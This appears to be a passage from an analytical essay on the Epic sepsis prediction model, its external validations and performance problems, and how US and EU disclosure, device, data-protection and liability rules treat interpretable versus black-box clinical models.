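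Patients benefit from interpretability mainly through the people who check models for them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study that used citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence before deciding. Participants were less likely to prioritize interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields, which fits London's view of what patients want.

Explanations can also make patients more satisfied with a diagnosis, depending on the format. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, a simple chart of each outcome's likelihood improved satisfaction, but a written account of the system's logic did not on its own. Greater satisfaction doesn't protect a patient from a wrong diagnosis, and it could make the patient less likely to question one.

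A short formula lets patients check the facts about themselves. Rudin describes a criminal-risk score that requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter 1% of the facts incorrectly, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record. With a five-item checklist, the figure is about 5%, and a patient who sees the list can point out any mistake.

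## The Epic sepsis model and the rules on disclosing how clinical software works

Patients and auditors can check a short formula only if its owner lets them see it. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, usually one of the easier models to read. But Epic treated it as proprietary, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly.

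### How the model spread

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Epic released the model in 2018. Guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and hospitals that used Epic's records already had the model in their software. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

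Epic had developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News). Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Customers could read the fact sheet but had no published study to compare it with.

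### The Michigan test

In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of the Epic sepsis model on 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the table shows how many the model flagged at a threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 |
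| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospital stays. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven of every eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis cases it flagged, doctors had given antibiotics in time in all but 183 without needing the alert. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one they might have treated sooner.

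Epic replied that each health system has to choose its own threshold, balancing missed cases against false alarms. That is true, but it doesn't address the main finding, because the AUC measures performance across all thresholds. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also triggered even more alerts.

Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes alone. The Michigan team used clinical criteria as well, which gave a more precise time of onset.

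The timing of the score matters because the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, the score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 14:00. A test that counts the 10:15 score credits the model with almost four hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose. Wong and colleagues list the antibiotic predictor, the billing-code labels and poor transfer between hospitals as possible reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of other evaluations.

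Later tests gave mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several studies. The studies that Wong and colleagues cite for the model's poor ranking and calibration include *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, by Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), which covers two county emergency departments.

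### A simple formula that outsiders could not read

The first Epic model was a black box in Rudin's second sense for most people, because Epic withheld it. Epic said in 2021 that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. Patients, journalists and researchers elsewhere could not, and the Michigan authors complained that vendors keep performance evidence in confidential documents that no journal has reviewed (HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021)).

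An open formula would probably have exposed the antibiotic problem early. A doctor who sees that ordering antibiotics raises the score will ask whether the model is predicting sepsis or following the doctor's own decisions. Critics of the veterans' suicide model could raise a similar objection because they had its list of variables. Epic's customers could apparently have raised it too, so giving a few busy administrators access to a model's details does not guarantee that anyone will examine them.

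Secrecy is much easier to fix than complexity, since Epic could have published the model's weights in an afternoon. But vendors have a commercial reason to keep a formula secret, because a rival can copy a regression once it has the weights. This reason is weaker for Epic than for most companies, because much of the model's value came from already being inside the hospital's software. Vendors could also protect a formula without hiding it from everyone, for example by showing it to auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

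The Michigan team showed that the model performed poorly, and did so without publishing its formula. A hospital that has the software can therefore validate a model whose formula is secret, but secrecy makes it harder for others to find out why a model fails and to correct it.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, so its complexity now also makes it a black box. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients before they switch it on. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

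Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. For the middle rows, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
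| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The original model's AUC at the same sites was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at all four. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing regression with boosted trees, because Epic had also addressed the earlier criticisms of its methods and the four sites had tuned the new model to their own patients. A regression with the same improvements might have achieved much of the gain.

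The thresholds differ enough that a hospital can't borrow another's settings. A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. The last row reflects a limitation of the new model, whose scores in the first hour are unreliable until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. With those patients included, the model flagged at most about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases in time, rather than 60%.

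The AUC also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. A patient who stays ten days gets 960 scores. Evaluating by patient typically means checking whether the highest score was high enough, while evaluating by prediction means checking whether each score correctly indicated what would happen next. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports that the second version's AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. The lower figures are closer to a nurse's experience when an alert appears.

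Alerts may also have made the model look better than it was. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates didn't change after the switch. Their study wasn't designed to test whether the new model saves lives.

Some hospitals use deep networks to predict sepsis. The University of California San Diego developed one of them, COMPOSER, which has a higher reported AUC than the second version of Epic's model. A rule that required interpretability would treat COMPOSER differently from Epic's original regression.

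### The American label and its withdrawal

In late 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies records software, began requiring developers to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool in certified software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. The attributes covered the tool's developer and funder, intended use, training data, validation, performance and maintenance. Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide them in plain language that users could access from the software (HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024)).

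The same rule applied to regressions and deep networks. Epic had to tell its customers how well its sepsis model performed and how it had been validated, but did not have to publish the weights. The rule specifically required vendors to disclose the use of demographic, social and health-assessment data, so a vendor could probably have complied without mentioning antibiotic orders. It covered tools that the software developer supplied, but not networks that hospitals had built for themselves.

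ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. It first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to remove the AI "model card" from another (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model card. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents this as a way to reduce developers' costs. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, so Epic must supply the 31 facts for only about three more weeks.

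Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out ONC's reasons for proposing to remove the cards. Clinicians rarely opened them, compliance was expensive, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards were mainly for the committees that buy and monitor software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

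The critics have the better argument. The evidence on explanations also suggests that busy clinicians are poor at catching a model's errors, while developers and auditors have the time. Even if no nurse reads a model's card, a hospital's safety committee can learn from it that the vendor tested the model only against billing codes. Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital has little bargaining power with the company that runs its records.

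The anti-discrimination rule will also be harder to follow. Since May 2025, it has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. After 28 December, hospitals will have to ask vendors to find out whether their models use race.

### The FDA's test of independent review

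American law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA oversight, if it meets four criteria. The software can't analyse images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision rather than direct it. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

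The FDA doesn't read the fourth criterion as a requirement for interpretable models, although it sounds like one. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the model, and give patient-specific information, such as missing values. The agency gives the same advice for simple and complex software, including products whose workings the developer keeps secret.

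The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a medical device. It reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision has no time to review the basis for the alert, and that people rely too heavily on automated advice when they are in a hurry. This reasoning applies to any model, so Epic's original regression would count as a device even if Epic printed the formula on every screen, and so would COMPOSER.

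Urgency can change the answer for the same calculation, as these examples from the guidance show.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA treats it as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk, but for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide an immediate response |

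In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. The 2026 revision moved urgency to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions stays the same, and that it still hasn't defined which decisions count as urgent.

Readability could matter more for slower decisions. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram report fails partly because it doesn't show the doctor which variables most influenced the suggestion. A regression's largest contributions can be listed exactly. A deep network would need a post-hoc method such as SHAP, and the guidance leaves unclear whether that would be enough. If the network analyzed the mammogram image, it would fail the first criterion regardless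 of the explanation.

Device developers generally have to show the FDA evidence of safety and performance before selling a device, and to supply labelling for users, but they don't have to publish their models' weights. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't specify what the agency will do about sepsis alerts that hundreds of hospitals already use.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which would normally include a commercial sepsis model. The Act's definition of AI is broad enough to cover a logistic regression whose weights come from data, although developers of very simple models might dispute that.

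Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The supplier must give the hospital instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The instructions must also include information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that staff can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its advice. Suppliers must also document the system's logic and main design choices, but they show these documents to assessors and regulators rather than to the public.

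Under these duties, a hospital would have received accuracy figures for Epic's first model, and an assessor could have asked why antibiotic orders were among its inputs. A network such as COMPOSER could meet the same requirements with good test results and clear instructions, perhaps along with a post-hoc explanation.

The EU has postponed these duties, however. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, the date has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Models on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their suppliers significantly change the design, although suppliers to public authorities must comply by August 2030. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that these articles no longer apply directly to medical devices,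 and that the rules on devices cover their AI instead.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The hospital, not the supplier, must provide the explanation. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A patient whom a model placed at the back of an emergency department's queue could probably ask for an explanation, but a ward patient whose sepsis the same model missed probably could not.

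The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter whose duties the EU postponed, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the EU postponed the classification rules too, so a patient would have difficulty relying on it before December 2027.

### The Court of Justice on explaining a score

Patients already have a narrower right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the organisation normally has a month to answer. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, which began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

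The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually used to turn the personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. It could be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

On this reasoning, Epic couldn't satisfy the law just by giving a patient its regression weights. It could tell the patient that the score was 4, that the alert threshold was 6, and that a higher heart rate would have added 3 points. A hospital could give the same kind of answer from COMPOSER by changing the heart rate and running the network again. Under the ruling, the regression therefore has little advantage over COMPOSER, except that its answer is easier to verify. A short checklist could do better because its whole formula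 is easy to understand.

The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. To protect its formula, a company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. Vendors therefore can't refuse every request by calling the model proprietary, though they can still keep formulas from the public.

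The main obstacle to applying the rule on automated decisions to sepsis scores is that a doctor or nurse usually makes the final decision. An earlier ruling on the German credit agency Schufa held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. A hospital whose staff always follow the score might therefore come under the rule. Courts haven't established how much independent judgement clinicians must exercise for the hospital to fall outside it.

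### Whether any rule requires an interpretable model

None of these rules requires a simple interpretable model. They set out what a supplier or hospital must tell people about a model, so a deep network can comply if someone can describe and test it adequately. The table shows where the type of model could still matter.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Status in early December 2026 | Extra work for a deep network |
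|---|---|---|---|
| US source attributes | Hospital staff | End on 28 December 2026 | None |
| US device rules, urgent alerts | FDA, and users through labelling | In force | More testing, perhaps |
| US exemption for slower decisions | Clinicians | In force | Showing which variables mattered |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Hospitals and their staff | From 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Possibly a post-hoc explanation |
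| AI Act, Article 86 | Patients, for listed uses only | Disputable until 2 December 2027 | Finding the main reasons for a decision |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | Patients, if the decision is automated | In force | Rerunning the model with changed data |

None of these laws adopts Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well, or even the weaker version, which would require developers to report the accuracy of an interpretable alternative. Regulators could add the reporting requirement without deciding which model a hospital should buy, and it would have been useful when Epic replaced its regression with boosted trees.

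### Who is responsible when the score is wrong

Suppose a patient's score is 4 and the hospital's threshold is 6, so no alert sounds. A nurse is reassured by the lack of an alert, treatment starts six hours late, and the patient dies. The family could blame the clinicians, the hospital or the vendor, but who is at fault depends on why the score was low.

An expert with access to the formula might find that a high lactate level, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, would have raised the score from 4 to 7, but nobody had entered the result. The failure was then in the hospital's records. If the result had been entered and the formula left it out, the family has a stronger case against the vendor. If a score of 4 already meant a substantial risk at that hospital, the threshold was too high. An expert could investigate a deep network in much the same way by running it with different inputs,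 so access matters more than readability for this purpose. However, an error in a network may not be traceable to a particular weight, as it can be in a regression.

Clinicians in most countries are liable if they fail to give the care a reasonable colleague would have given. A low score is therefore a poor defence if the patient had obvious signs of sepsis. Ignoring a high score isn't automatically negligent, since 88% of flagged patients in the Michigan data from 2018 and 2019 did not have sepsis, but a reasonable doctor would still be expected to look at the patient before dismissing the alert. The software usually records when an alert appeared and who dismissed it, which could make an override look careless in hindsight.

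Lawyers can criticise clinicians for following a bad score or for overriding a good one, and clinicians may have no way of telling the two apart at the time. An open formula would help a little, because a doctor could record a specific reason for disagreeing, such as a chronic illness that raises the score without any infection. Very few courts have ruled on clinical prediction models, so it is unclear whether an alert changes what a reasonable doctor must do. If a hospital requires staff to respond to every alert, that rule would probably count as evidence against someone who didn't.

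Hospitals may be liable for choosing a poor model, setting the wrong threshold or failing to monitor the results. Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying that each health system was responsible for setting the threshold, which supports such a claim. The study has been public since 2021, so an organisation that still uses the original model would struggle to argue that nobody could have known about its problems. Contracts can also shift costs from the vendor to the hospital, even though the hospital may know less about the model.

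Claims against vendors are difficult in the United States. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, which determines whether strict product liability applies. The vendor can argue that a clinician made the final decision. The family must also show that a correct alert would have changed the outcome, which is hard if doctors already suspected sepsis. Full premarket approval by the FDA blocks many claims under state law, while the more common clearance process usually doesn't.

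The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make such claims easier. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. Vendors can also be liable for defects caused by later updates or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. Models already in use generally stay under the 1985 rules.

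The directive also lets a court order a vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets, if a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the vendor can try to rebut this. This would give a company in Epic's position a strong reason to hand over its formula.

Technical complexity can also help the patient. If it makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, whichever the patient has shown to be likely. This presumption might apply to a patient harmed by a deep network but not to one harmed by a regression, which an expert can read. Vendors of black-box models could therefore face more risk in court than vendors of readable ones, though no court has yet applied the new rules.

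The directive covers manufacturers, so claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on each country's law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025. A hospital can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into use. That could matter for models like Epic's second version, which hospitals tune to their own patients. The vendor probably remains responsible if it supplies and controls the tuning process, but a court might hold a hospital liable for the result of retraining the model on its own.
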